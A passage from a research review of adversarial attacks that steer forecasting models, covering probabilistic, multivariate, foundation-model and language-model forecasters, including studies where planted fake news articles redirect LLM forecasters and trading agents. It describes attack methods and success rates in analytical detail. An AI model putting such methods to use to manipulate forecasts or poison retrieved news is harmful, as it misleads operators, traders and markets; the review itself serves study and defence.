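| Transformer readings (ETTm1) | 0.358 | 0.262 | 0.210 | 0.198 |
| Weather | 0.216 | 0.125 | 0.093 | 0.086 |
| Electricity use | 0.247 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.154 |

Most of the improvement over PGD came from optimising the input directly. On the transformer readings, direct optimisation accounts for 0.052 of the 0.064 gain, and the frequency loss accounts for the remaining 0.012. Across all six datasets and both models, the frequency loss reduced the distance by between 0.001 and 0.016. The researchers chose w from four values, and picking the best of several settings can by itself produce a small advantage.

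Fre-CW also did better than PGD in untargeted tests. On a second set of transformer readings (ETTh2), it raised PatchTST's mean squared error from 0.274 to 0.523, while PGD raised it to 0.461.

The evidence that Fre-CW is harder to notice is weaker. Feng and colleagues plotted one altered series that had fewer small spikes than the version without the frequency loss, but they did not test it with a detector. The frequency check that Govindarajulu and colleagues suggested would be an obvious one to try. Deng and colleagues do nearly the opposite for weather maps, allowing larger changes in the fine, high-frequency detail to keep the altered map close to the original.

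### One record, many forecasts

All the steering attacks above compute a new perturbation for each input window, so one reading needs several false values, the conflict Su and colleagues pointed out.

Two input windows are enough to show the problem. The demand model forecasts hour 4 from window A, which covers hours 1 to 3, and hour 5 from window B, which covers hours 2 to 4. The attacker wants both forecasts as high as possible and can change each reading by up to 50 MW.

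| Reading | Change for window A | Change for window B | One change for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | +50 | not used | +50 |
| Hour 2 | −50 | +50 | −50 |
| Hour 3 | +50 | −50 | +50 |
| Hour 4 | not used | +50 | +50 |

If the true reading for hour 3 was 1,000 MW, the attack on window A requires the record to show 1,050 MW and the attack on window B requires it to show 950 MW, but a single record can't contain both. An attacker who could rewrite the data between the two forecasts might be able to supply both values, though anyone who kept a copy would see that past readings had changed.

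The attacker can resolve the conflict by adding up each reading's effects on the two forecasts, as the last column shows. Raising hour 3 by 1 MW adds 0.7 to forecast A and subtracts 0.2 from forecast B, a net gain of 0.5, so the attacker raises it. Raising hour 2 has a net effect of −0.1, so the attacker lowers it. Forecast A then rises by 50 MW and forecast B by 20 MW. The total of 70 MW is the most any record can achieve, although separate perturbations would suggest 100 MW.

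Su and colleagues do the same with neural networks. In each round, their method calculates the gradient for every window, adds up the gradients that belong to the same reading, and moves that reading one step in the resulting direction. It also carries over momentum from earlier rounds. The method takes about as much computation as ordinary PGD, because it still calculates only one gradient per window in each round.

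Their tests were untargeted, but they show how much weaker an attack can become when it has to produce a single record. On road traffic data, FGSM raised the mean squared error of TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster, by 86% when every window had its own perturbation. When the researchers chose one of the conflicting values at random for each reading, the increase fell to 3.8%. Random choice is a crude repair, so the 3.8% figure overstates the loss, but even the researchers' purpose-built method raised the error by only 15.5%, less than a fifth of the original increase.

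This casts some doubt on the wind power results. Heinrich and colleagues built their test cases by sliding a window forward one hour at a time and attacked each case separately, so the same wind speed could have different false values in neighbouring cases. That might be realistic for an attacker who alters each new weather forecast as it comes out, since forecasts for the same hour normally change between releases. It would be much less realistic for someone falsifying a stored record of measurements. Nobody appears to have repeated the exact-target attacks with one consistent change per reading.

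The large white-box effects can also almost disappear when the attacker has to use a surrogate model. The FGSM perturbations that raised TimesNet's error by 86% raised the error of three other forecasters by an average of only 0.17%. A larger share of the effect transferred on the electricity transformer data, where the white-box effect was already small. Su and colleagues' method raised error by about 11% in the white-box setting and by about 6.5% when they applied the perturbations to other models.

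## Steering probabilistic forecasts: means, event probabilities and related series

The attacks in the last section changed single-valued forecasts. When the forecast is a distribution, an attacker can target its mean, a quantile (the value the outcome should stay below with a stated probability), the width of a prediction interval, or the probability of an event such as a price crossing a limit.

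An attacker can change some of these quantities without changing the others. Suppose forecast demand is normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 MW and a standard deviation of 100 MW, and the operator will run short if demand exceeds 1,150 MW.

| Forecast | Mean (MW) | Standard deviation (MW) | 90% interval (MW) | Stated chance of a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 100 | 836 to 1,164 | 6.7% |
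| Higher mean | 1,050 | 100 | 886 to 1,214 | 15.9% |
| Wider | 1,000 | 150 | 753 to 1,247 | 15.9% |
| Narrower | 1,000 | 75 | 877 to 1,123 | 2.3% |

Widening the distribution by 50% raises the stated risk of a shortage as much as adding 50 MW to the mean does. Changing the width adds no mean error, so a check for systematic bias would not detect it, but it harms decisions that depend on the spread. If the operator sets its reserve to keep the stated risk at 5%, the narrower forecast cuts that reserve from 164 MW to 123 MW. The true risk then rises to about 11% if the original forecast was right. To detect this, the operator would have to count how often demand falls outside the 90% interval, which would happen 22% of the time instead of 10%.

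An attacker can describe the same goal as a quantile or as an event probability. For example, an attacker who wants the 90% quantile of demand to be 1,200 MW needs the forecast to assign a 10% probability to demand above 1,200 MW.

### Forecasts built from random samples

In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) attacked forecasters based on DeepAR, a model in Amazon's SageMaker machine-learning toolkit. DeepAR is an LSTM that outputs the mean and standard deviation of a distribution for the next value. To forecast further ahead, it draws a random value from that distribution, feeds it back in as input, and repeats. Each run produces one possible future, called a sample path.

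The average over many paths can estimate almost any quantity of interest. For example, the expected demand at hour 18 is the average of the paths at that hour, and the probability that a share price rises by 5% within ten days is the fraction of paths in which it does. Dang-Nhu and colleagues call such a quantity a statistic, χ(y), where y is a sample path. The attacker chooses a target t for its expected value and minimises

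‖δ‖ + c × distance( E[ χ(y) ], t )

Here E is the average over the futures the model generates from the altered input x + δ, and c sets how much weight the target gets relative to the size of the perturbation. The researchers ran the attack with many values of c, from 0.01 to a million for share prices, and kept the best result within the budget. This exact-target attack constrains only one number, so the rest of the forecast can move freely.

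### Getting a gradient from random draws

The attacker needs to know how E[χ(y)] responds to a small change in the input. This expectation may have a formula for one step ahead, but over many steps each draw affects the next distribution, and in general there is no formula. Comparing two forecasts made from slightly different inputs doesn't work well either. With 50 draws and a standard deviation of 100 MW, two averages typically differ by about 20 MW by chance, which would hide the effect of changing a reading by 1 MW.

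Dang-Nhu and colleagues compared two ways around this. The first, the score-function estimator, uses the fact that changing the input makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely. It multiplies the statistic for each sample by the slope of that sample's log-probability, and averages the results:

gradient ≈ average of χ(y) × ∇ log q( y | x + δ )

where q is the probability density that the model assigns to the sample. The second, the reparametrisation estimator, separates the randomness from the input. It draws standard normal numbers η first, keeps them fixed, and writes each value as

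y = μ + σ × η

Since μ and σ are ordinary outputs of the network, the attacker can now calculate how fast each sample changes with the input and average those rates over the samples.

For example, suppose a one-step forecast has a mean of 0.9 times the last reading plus 100 MW and a standard deviation that is always 100 MW. If the last reading is 1,000 MW, the mean forecast is also 1,000 MW, and its correct gradient with respect to that reading is 0.9.

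| Draw η | Sample y (MW) | Score-function slope | Reparametrisation slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1,100 | 1,100 × 0.9 × 100 / 100² = 9.9 | 0.9 |
| −1 | 900 | 900 × 0.9 × (−100) / 100² = −8.1 | 0.9 |

The two score-function slopes average 0.9, but each is far from that value. Single-draw slopes have a standard deviation of about 9.1, so an estimate averaged over 50 draws, the number used in the attacks, would have the wrong sign about a quarter of the time. Subtracting the mean forecast from y before multiplying, a standard correction that the researchers' formula omits, would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.3. The reparametrisation estimator has no noise in this example. It has some over several steps, or when σ also depends on the input, but usually much less than the score-function estimator.

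The reparametrisation estimator works poorly for event probabilities. In any one path, a price either crosses the limit or it doesn't, and a tiny change in the input almost never alters the outcome. The slope is therefore zero for nearly every path, even though the probability depends on the input. An attacker could use the noisier score-function estimator, or replace the yes-or-no outcome with a smooth curve. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a smooth curve to attack classifiers that output a set of possible labels, aiming to make the set larger.

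Dang-Nhu and colleagues list event probabilities among their statistics, including the chance that a limit order (an instruction to trade once the price reaches a set level) goes through. But they used these probabilities only to test forecast quality. Their attacks steered expected returns and expected electricity use, so they did not show that an attacker could steer the probability of an event.

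### Electricity use at hour 18

The electricity model used 168 hourly measurements of one customer's consumption to predict the next 24. The researchers attacked 2,590 test cases from a dataset of 370 customers, aiming to make the expected consumption at hour 18 either 50% higher or 50% lower than the original forecast.

With a budget of 1.0, the attack caused an under-estimate of at least 20% in about 70% of cases. That is a large shift, but well below the 50% target. If the budget is in the same relative units as in the share-price tests, 1.0 would let the attacker change every reading by about 7.7%, or a few by much more.

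Raising the forecast was harder than lowering it. With a budget of 0.8, the median under-estimate was 20% and the median over-estimate about 15%. Dang-Nhu and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, because they saw no such difference with share prices.

The lowered forecasts often stayed close to the original forecasts for the first few hours and fell well below them later. An operator who compared the early hours with actual consumption would have had little reason to distrust the forecast for hour 18. The attack took about three hours for a batch of 256 cases on one graphics card, which would leave time to alter a single day-ahead forecast.

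### Share prices

For the share-price tests, the researchers trained models on S&P 500 companies, using three years of data at a time and testing on the following year, from 1993 to 2000. Each model read 241 daily prices and predicted the next ten.

The budget limits the total change to the prices, measured by squaring each price's percentage change, adding the squares and taking the square root. A budget of 0.016 allows the attacker to change one price by 1.6%, ten prices by 0.51% each, or 100 prices by 0.16% each.

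In the first test, the model classified each share as "buy" if the 95% confidence interval for its expected return lay entirely above the average return of all the shares, "sell" if it lay entirely below, and "uncertain" otherwise. The interval reflects only the error from using a limited number of sample paths and shrinks as the model draws more of them, so the "uncertain" label is a poor guide to how risky a share is.

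The attacker tried to turn every "buy" or "uncertain" into a "sell", and every "sell" or "uncertain" into a "buy", by aiming for an expected return 3 percentage points beyond the threshold. With a budget of 0.1, attacks using the reparametrisation estimator succeeded in 16% more cases than those using the score-function estimator. In a variant where the model forecast the price on day 5 given an assumed price on day 10, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time at the same budget. The researchers describe the success rates in the two settings as very similar.

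The second test attacked a trading strategy that bought the ten shares with the highest expected returns and bet against the ten with the lowest. Without an attack, it gained nearly 1% over ten days. The attacker tried to reverse the ranking by giving each share the target

t = τ − 0.1 × ( r − τ )

where τ is the average return and r is the share's actual return over the next ten days. If τ is 1%, a share that will rise by 11% gets a target of 0%, and one that will fall by 9% gets a target of 2%. A budget of 0.016 was enough to make the strategy lose money.

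This result shows that the model was very sensitive to small changes, but it is weak evidence of a practical threat, because the attacker had to know every share's actual return ten days ahead. Someone with that knowledge would not need to tamper with a model. A more realistic attacker could mirror the model's own forecasts instead, as Kortmann and Cramer did with electricity prices, but would probably do less damage.

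The tests also let the attacker change past prices without affecting future ones, although in the researchers' scenario the attacker is a trader who moves prices by buying and selling. The test set contains about a million windows, roughly one per share per trading day. The same price therefore appears in many windows, so the conflict between overlapping windows that Su and colleagues describe applies here too.

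A later attack on financial forecasts, *Targeted Manipulation* (2025), steers the slope of predictions from N-HiTS, a newer neural forecaster. An attacker can choose a slope without knowing future prices.

### Changing one forecast through other series

If a model uses data from other shares to forecast a target share, an attacker can change the other shares' data and leave the target's own data alone. An operator who notices a strange forecast will probably check the target's past prices first.

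A simple model might forecast a town's demand as 0.7 times the town's last reading, plus 0.2 times the reading from a second town and 0.1 times the reading from a third. An attacker who can change one reading by 50 MW could move the forecast by 35 MW by changing the first town's. The same change to the second town's reading would move the forecast by only 10 MW, but the first town's records would still be genuine.

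Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, extended the attack on a chosen statistic to this situation. The attacker minimises

‖ E[ χ(z) ] − t ‖²

where z is the forecast for all the series. There are three constraints: no single value may change by more than η, at most κ series may change, and the target series may not change at all.

Finding the best few series to alter would require checking a huge number of combinations, so the researchers used two approximations. The deterministic version runs PGD as if it could change every series, then undoes the changes to all but the κ non-target series with the largest total changes. This is rather crude, because the changes it keeps were best only in combination with those it undoes, and a large change to a series doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the target.

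The probabilistic version instead learns a probability of altering each series and what changes to make, then draws an attack at random. The limit κ applies only to the average number of altered series, so a single attack may alter more than κ.

The forecaster was DeepVAR, a relative of DeepAR that predicts several series together, in this case ten. On electricity data, the attacker aimed to change the forecast for the first customer 24 hours ahead. The table gives the undefended model's weighted quantile loss, which measures the error of nine quantiles from 10% to 90%.

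| Other series the attacker may alter | Deterministic attack | Probabilistic attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.285 | 0.291 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.436 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.914 |
| 9 | 0.828 | 1.032 |

Altering five of the nine other series doubled the loss with the deterministic attack and tripled it with the probabilistic one. The evidence that altering a single series works is weaker. The deterministic attack raised the loss by 20%, but the reported variation was about ±0.17 for the loss before the attack and ±0.21 for the loss after it.

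Results on road traffic were also weaker. Deterministic attacks that altered one or three series slightly reduced the loss, from 0.228 to 0.219 and 0.215 respectively. The probabilistic attack was no stronger than the deterministic one when they could alter five or more series.

These figures measure forecast error, not how close the forecasts came to their targets. Liu and colleagues targeted half and twice the original forecast, then reported whichever gave the larger error. The attacks may have steered the forecasts well, but a forecast that moved in the wrong direction could also have produced a large error.

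The budget also allowed each value to change by up to half of the largest value in the recent data, which an operator would probably notice in the altered series. The attack is hard to notice mainly if nobody looks at those series or if another organisation supplies them.

An attacker also needs to know how the series affect one another. A perturbation that Liu and colleagues designed for one customer's data, using a model of that customer alone, raised the loss on the other customer's forecast from 0.288 to 0.322. A perturbation designed with the multivariate model raised it to 0.390, an increase three times as large. The same indirect approach has since appeared in training-time attacks, including *BadTime* (2025), which hides its trigger in variables that strongly influence the target.

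### Steering the whole distribution

The more recent *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) targets uncertainty directly by letting the attacker choose an entire target distribution. The attack minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the model's prediction, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. It was tested on Bayesian regression and classification models, which average over many plausible parameter values, but not on time series.

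In one example, a winery reports slightly false chemical measurements to a rating agency, aiming for a predicted quality distribution with twice the original mean and four times the variance. The attack raised the predicted probability that the wine's quality exceeded 7.5 from almost zero to over 0.9. Most of this increase must have come from the higher mean, because a normal distribution has a 90% chance of exceeding 7.5 only if its mean is well above 7.5.

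Their results for Californian house prices suggest that the width was much harder to change than the mean. The target again had twice the mean and four times the variance. With a budget of 0.2, the divergence fell from 4.00 to 0.82, and with a budget of 0.5 it was 0.89. If an attack moved a normal distribution's mean all the way to such a target but left its variance alone, the remaining divergence would be

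2 − ½ − ln 2 ≈ 0.81

So the attack probably moved the mean most of the way and hardly changed the width. This makes sense for a linear model trained on thousands of records, because nearly all of its uncertainty is random noise, which the model treats as constant. The attacker can increase the uncertainty only by moving the inputs to values where the model had little training data.

DeepAR may be more vulnerable in this respect because it calculates σ from the recent data. An attacker might be able to widen its forecast by making past readings look more volatile, or narrow it by smoothing them. Neither Dang-Nhu and colleagues nor Arce and colleagues tested this.

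Arce and colleagues found it easier to raise a model's uncertainty about familiar images than to lower its uncertainty about unfamiliar ones. If forecasting models behave similarly, which is very uncertain, causing a false alarm would be easier than hiding a real risk.

These attacks often worked with only partial knowledge. In another wine test, the attacker wanted to raise an expected market value from about 1.4 to 3. The attacker missed the target by 0.43 when it knew only the seven most useful of the eleven measurements, and by 1.36 when it knew only the seven least useful. Not knowing the network's architecture made almost no difference.

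### Intervals that no longer mean what they say

Many newer forecasters output the limits of an interval directly, so an attacker doesn't need to differentiate through random samples. The household-electricity model that Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues attacked does this, and its adjustment from held-back data is a fixed margin Q:

[ lower limit − Q, upper limit + Q ]

This method, conformal prediction, guarantees that the interval will contain the true value with the stated probability, on average, if new data resemble the held-back data. An attack breaks that condition. Because Q is fixed, a perturbation that lowers the network's upper limit by 50 MW also lowers the final upper limit by 50 MW. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues did not try to steer the interval.

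One response is to calculate Q from data altered by a simulated attack. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on how often the resulting predictions contain the true value when the test data are also attacked.

An attacker could instead falsify the data used to calculate Q. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) considers a group of organisations that pool their calibration scores, which measure how badly past predictions missed. Members can make everyone's intervals too narrow by reporting scores near zero, or too wide by reporting the highest possible scores.

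An attacker needs far fewer false scores to make the intervals very wide than to reduce their coverage substantially. Suppose the group sets Q at the 90% quantile of the pooled scores and a fifth of the scores are false. If the false scores are all zero, the intervals still contain the true value 87.5% of the time, because (90 − 20) / 80 = 0.875. To reduce the coverage to 80% with zeros, an attacker would have to supply half of all the scores. If that fifth are all at the maximum instead, the honest scores fill only the lowest 80% of the pool, so the 90% quantile is a false score and the intervals become as wide as the scale allows.

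Attacks can also bias event probabilities in one direction. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025), PGD attacks on a credit model raised its calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, from 0.045 to 0.081. The model systematically overestimated the chance of default among the borrowers it rated riskiest, and the portfolio's expected loss rose by about 5%.

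Training a model to resist standard attacks may not protect its predicted probabilities. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained image classifier withstood standard attacks but did worse against attacks that targeted its uncertainty.

For series such as demand and prices, there appears to be no published test in which an attacker steers an interval's width or an event's probability to a chosen value. The models have improved since DeepAR. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler and colleagues (2026) found that five recent pretrained forecasters were better calibrated than two older types of model, and were not generally overconfident or underconfident. But they tested ordinary data, so their results don't show how much an attacker could change the stated probabilities.

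## Steering pretrained and language-model forecasters

An operator has to train DeepAR or a wind power network on past data of the same kind before using it. A time-series foundation model removes that step because its developer has already trained it on a large collection of series from many fields. Users supply a stretch of their own data and get a forecast with no further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. Anand and colleagues describe one such model, TimesFM, which Google trained on billions of data points. Other users forecast with a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. They can write past values out as text and have the model continue the sequence, or ask whether a share price will rise this week and let the model search the news.

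### The same model for everyone

Many foundation models are public, so an attacker can download the exact parameters that an operator uses. This gives the attacker white-box access without breaking in or training a surrogate. Avoiding a surrogate helps because perturbations designed on one neural forecaster sometimes lose almost all their effect on another. The attacker still has to find out how much history the operator gives the model, how the operator cleans it, and whether the operator has fine-tuned the model on private data.

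Other models, such as TimeGPT, run on a company's servers, and outsiders can only send data and receive forecasts. But any customer can do that, so an attacker can practise on the same service the victim uses.

A weakness in a widely used model affects all its users, and someone who released a pretrained model with a hidden trigger could also affect everyone who used it. TimesFM is harder to attack than DeepVAR in one respect. It forecasts each series separately, so an attacker can't steer the forecast for one series by altering related ones.

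### Six foundation models

Zhang and colleagues tested six pretrained forecasters: TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS. They used eight public datasets, including electricity use, solar power, road traffic, sales and births, and each model forecast from the latest 128 values. A single formula covers both degradation and steering:

maximise σ × L( f(x + δ), z )

An untargeted attack sets σ to +1 and z to the model's original forecast, which pushes the new forecast away from the original. A steering attack uses the same procedure but sets σ to −1 and z to the attacker's target, which pulls the forecast toward that target. The targets were copies of the original forecast that had been turned upside down, halved, doubled, given a steady drift, or shifted over only a quarter or half of the horizon.

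The budget limits both the number of readings the attacker may change (between a quarter of them and all of them) and the size of each change. By default the attacker changes the latest readings, because the forecasts were most sensitive to those. The size limit is ε times the variance of the input, which is odd because variance is in squared units, so the limit depends on the unit of measurement. For demand with a standard deviation of 100 MW, an ε of 0.25 would allow changes of 2,500 MW per reading, but the same data in gigawatts would allow only 2.5 MW. Standardising every series first would remove this problem, but if the researchers did that, their budgets run from 0.25 to 1 standard deviation. That is well above the 0.15 in the wind power study, and the researchers' description of the perturbations as "minimal" seems to understate their size.

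PGD can be used on four of the models. Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort values into a fixed set of categories, which leaves no gradient for PGD to follow, so the attacks on them use only queries. The main query method, SimBA, picks a pattern and adds a small amount of it to the input. If that helps, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise it subtracts the pattern instead, and if that also fails, it moves on to another one.

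The table shows what share of the distance to the target each attack closed, on average. A score of 100% would mean that the forecast reached the target, and a negative score means that it ended up farther away than it started.

| Model | Upside down, PGD | Upside down, queries | Halved, PGD | Halved, queries | Slow drift, PGD | Slow drift, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 58% | 42% | 70% | 61% | 78% | 63% |
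| TimeMoE | 23% | 42% | −13% | 60% | 15% | 54% |
| UniTS | 45% | 14% | −76% | −40% | −17% | −10% |
| Moirai | 48% | 18% | 60% | 16% | 60% | 29% |
| Chronos | – | 6% | – | −14% | – | 2% |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 37% | – | 69% | – | 48% |

TimesFM was the easiest to steer with full access, and untargeted attacks also degraded it the most. PGD raised its error on solar data to about 50 times normal, while the worst result for any of the other three was about 2.6 times normal. (These figures can't be compared directly with the steering scores, because an error can grow without limit but an attack can't close more than 100% of the distance to a target.) TimesFM was also among the most accurate of the six on clean data. *TS-Fault* (2026), which tests models on faulty data instead of deliberate attacks, similarly ranks TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai among the more accurate of 21 models on clean data and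 as the three least robust.

Queries alone steered TimeMoE much better than PGD did, so the model looks robust only in the PGD columns. An attacker with the parameters can also use queries, so full access can't be a disadvantage. TimeMoE's design probably disrupts the gradient, as Zhang and colleagues also suggest. The model sends each input through only some of its parts, and a small change to the input can alter which ones. PGD then searches badly, so its failure is weak evidence of how far a better attack could move the forecast.

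Shifting only part of the horizon was much harder. TimesFM was the only model on which PGD closed more than a fifth of the distance, and several models had scores far below zero, down to −616% for UniTS. The way the score is calculated partly explains these extreme values. Suppose the target adds 10 MW to only a quarter of the horizon. The original forecast is 2.5 MW from the target on average. An attack that raises the whole horizon by 10 MW matches the target exactly in the chosen quarter, but the average distance grows to 7.5 MW and the score is −200%. So the attacks may well have moved the chosen steps, but they could not leave the others unchanged. That would be a problem for an attacker who needs a false peak at 6 p.m. and an ordinary forecast for the rest of the day, though a saboteur might not care.

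A larger budget helped the attacker only up to a point, after which forecasts sometimes overshot the target. Giving the models more history made them more accurate but also more vulnerable to attack. When PGD could change half of the readings, lengthening the input from 128 readings to 512 increased the error more than sevenfold, although the attacker could also change four times as many readings.

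### Estimating a direction from queries

Liu and colleagues, who attacked language-model forecasters, assumed an attacker with no parameters, no training data and no knowledge of the future. Like the attacker who queries a load-forecasting service, this one has to work out a useful direction from the answers. The attacker requests a forecast for the true input x, adds a small random signal θ to the input, and requests another. If D is the distance between a forecast and the target, the estimated slope for reading i is

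slope_i ≈ ( D(x + θ) − D(x) ) / θ_i

The attacker then changes every reading by the full budget in the direction that should reduce D. (The published formula adds the sign of the slope where it should subtract it, which is probably a slip.)

This estimate is much cruder than a gradient. The numerator is the same for every reading, so the estimated slopes have either the same signs as the random signal or the opposite signs. In a linear model with 96 readings of equal weight, choosing the better of these two patterns would on average achieve about 8% of the largest possible shift. Averaging the estimate over many random signals would improve it but would require more queries.

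The attack still raised forecast error more than random noise of the same size in most tests. The researchers tried it on LLMTime, which has a general language model continue a written sequence of numbers, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa 2 and Mistral as the language models. They also attacked TimeGPT, Time-LLM (which adapts a language model to time series) and two ordinary neural forecasters. The five datasets covered electricity transformers (two sets), Istanbul traffic, weather and exchange rates. Each model used 96 values to predict the next 48, and the attack could change each reading by 2% of the dataset's mean. The table shows some of the mean squared errors.

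| Forecaster and data | No attack | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-4, traffic | 0.805 | 0.883 | 1.417 |
| LLMTime with GPT-4, transformers (ETTh1) | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| TimeGPT, exchange rates | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.578 |
| TimeGPT, transformers (ETTh1) | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| iTransformer, exchange rates | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| iTransformer, traffic | 1.081 | 1.103 | 1.097 |

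Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on language models are less robust than ordinary ones. That holds for GPT-4 on traffic data, where its error rose by 76%. It is less clear for TimeGPT, whose error rose by about 6% or less on three of the five datasets, about as much as iTransformer's. The language models they tested are also several generations old.

The attack has a target, but that target is white noise, a series of independent random values with the same mean and spread as the input, so the results don't show steering. The researchers also call the attacked forecasts a "random walk", which is different because each value in a random walk builds on the last one. Plots of these forecasts do show the link between successive values breaking down, as a white-noise target would require. The same two queries could also work with a falling demand curve as the target, but the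 study doesn't test that.

### Forecasters that search the news

An attacker may be able to influence a forecaster that searches the news just by publishing something, whereas altering a series of numbers requires access to the meter, market or file where the numbers originate or are stored. The idea predates current language models. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes how researchers fooled stock-prediction models by quoting an influential tweet with one or two words changed.

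The best evidence for steering comes from two studies published in autumn 2026. The more recent, *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), tested an attacker who knows only the forecasting question and publishes one invented news article. The study used 183 questions about share returns and 308 questions on sports, politics and economic data, drawn from prediction markets and a forecasting benchmark. Zhang and Stadie fixed in advance which way the attacker would push each forecast. The article reported an invented event that supported that direction, without stating the answer or giving the model instructions.

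When the researchers placed the article among the five passages the model used, it reversed 82% of the share forecasts that had pointed the other way and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts. When they reran the share forecasts without the article, 17% reversed, so some of the reversals were due to chance. Many of the original share forecasts were also close to zero, where a small change can flip the sign. But on 83 questions where the model had made a definite forecast against the attacker, one article reversed 76% of the forecasts.

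A genuine article in the same position typically moved a forecast return by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the invented one. The models had no way of checking recent events. When prompted directly to judge whether a passage was fabricated, they flagged 98% of the invented articles, but also 46% of the real ones.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, measured how far invented articles moved forecasters' probabilities. They added the articles to a collection of 17.4 million real ones and ran three forecasters, built on small open models, on 500 questions whose answers were already known. One invented article per question moved 56% of the eligible forecasts across the 50% line, and ten moved 89%. Those figures include the effect of adding relevant text of any kind. Five neutral articles moved 30% of one forecaster's eligible answers upwards and 17% downwards. With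 the neutral articles' effect subtracted, five slanted articles raised the average probability by 13 to 22 percentage points when the target was "yes". When the target was "no", which Lu and Zhang tested on two of the forecasters, the average fell by 13 and 15 points.

In one dramatic case, the forecast probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 rose from 15% to 95% after five articles about missing reserves. The articles had almost the same effect whether they were attributed to a major news agency or an obscure website.

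### Accuracy hides it again

Both studies confirm that accuracy is a poor test for steering. The table shows how often the forecasts in Zhang and Stadie's study got the direction of a share's return right.

| Share questions | Without the article | With the article |
|---|---|---|
| All 183 | 48% | 52% |
| 87 where the attacker's direction proved wrong | 50% | 15% |
| 96 where it proved right | 46% | 86% |

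The attacker was right about half the time, so the gains and losses cancelled out. The forecaster was in effect outputting the attacker's guess, so someone trading on it would have made the attacker's bets.

In one case the attack improved the forecasts. Only 15% of the questions in the study by Lu and Zhang ended in "yes", but one forecaster gave "yes" an average probability of 49%. Pushing it towards "yes" raised its Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (counted as 0 or 1), from its original 0.250 to 0.451. Pushing it towards "no" lowered the score to 0.217, so an operator who watched only the Brier score would have seen that attack as an improvement.

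### Whether the article gets found

These effects depend on the forecaster finding the article. Zhang and Stadie added their articles to an archive and let each system search as it normally would. Four simple systems found the article in 2% to 4% of runs on share questions, and a fifth found it in 15%. They also used published descriptions to rebuild two leading forecasting systems, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, which run eight or ten searchers per question. These found the article in 88% and 90% of runs. More thorough research made them more exposed, although each searcher also saw more genuine news, which diluted the false article.

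When the two systems ran their own searches, they reversed 33% and 41% of opposing share forecasts, and 63% and 74% of opposing political ones. They reversed sports forecasts least often, at 22% and 26%. The archives held only 3,000 to 4,500 passages each, so a planted article might be harder to find on the open web. But a large collection alone doesn't give much protection, since the forecasters in the other study retrieved 84% of the planted articles from a collection of millions.

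The effect was also weaker for longer-range forecasts. An article that reversed 72% of seven-day forecasts reversed 54% of 30-day ones. These models seem easier to steer in a chosen direction than to make uncertain. When given two invented articles pointing in opposite directions, they mentioned the conflict in 83% of their written explanations but still gave confident forecasts, following whichever article they gave more weight.

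### From forecasts to trades

Several related studies measure a language model's trades instead of its forecasts. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave invented posts to a trading agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, over about 10,000 decisions on 15 US shares. In the main test, the posts changed 62% of its decisions, counting any change. In a separate test with 990 runs, each post imitated a real kind of event and was meant to push the trade in a particular direction. The decision changed in 543 runs and matched the intended direction in 474 of those, so the attacker got the desired trade in about 48% of all runs. Vague posts about market mood steered the agent much less reliably than invented events such as a regulator's decision. When the vague posts changed a decision, they produced the intended trade only 52% of the time.

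A result from *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Three newer models, holding 300 shares in each test, sold all of them in response to a bad headline. Other studies provide less evidence about whether attacks can push a forecast in a chosen direction. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, changed 27% of an agent's Bitcoin decisions with subtly altered news, but counted any change as a success. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, hid text in headlines so that people could not see it but a language model would still process it. According to Wang and Saxena, this cut a trading system's annual returns by up to 17.7 percentage points, but that figure measures damage to the victim, not control over the forecast.

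### Forecasters that ignore their text

Text can't steer every forecasting model that accepts it. In *Semantics or Structure?*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested AURORA, MM-TSFLIB and TATS, three models that combine a numerical series with written reports such as energy bulletins. When they removed the reports, or replaced them with a fixed phrase or with reports from another time or on another subject, the average error changed by less than 0.5% in every case. Even a sentence that listed the true future values made almost no difference.

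On TATS the error changed by no more than about 0.001%. Average error can hide steering, but it is unlikely to hide much when the changes are this small. An attacker who rewrote the energy bulletins would probably have achieved nothing. The researchers did not try a sentence with a clear direction, such as one announcing a sharp rise, but they suggest it as a better test.

For two of the models, the improvement that earlier work had credited to text came from an accompanying column of numbers containing a simple forecast based on past values. By default, TATS takes half of its final forecast directly from that column. If an attacker could add 10 MW to every value there, the forecast would rise by 5 MW regardless of what was in the reports. So the evidence for steering through text is fairly strong for language models that answer questions about events and share prices, at least in simulated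 archives. No published work appears to demonstrate it for numerical forecasts of quantities such as electricity demand.

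## Biased demand forecasts: why too high and too low have different costs

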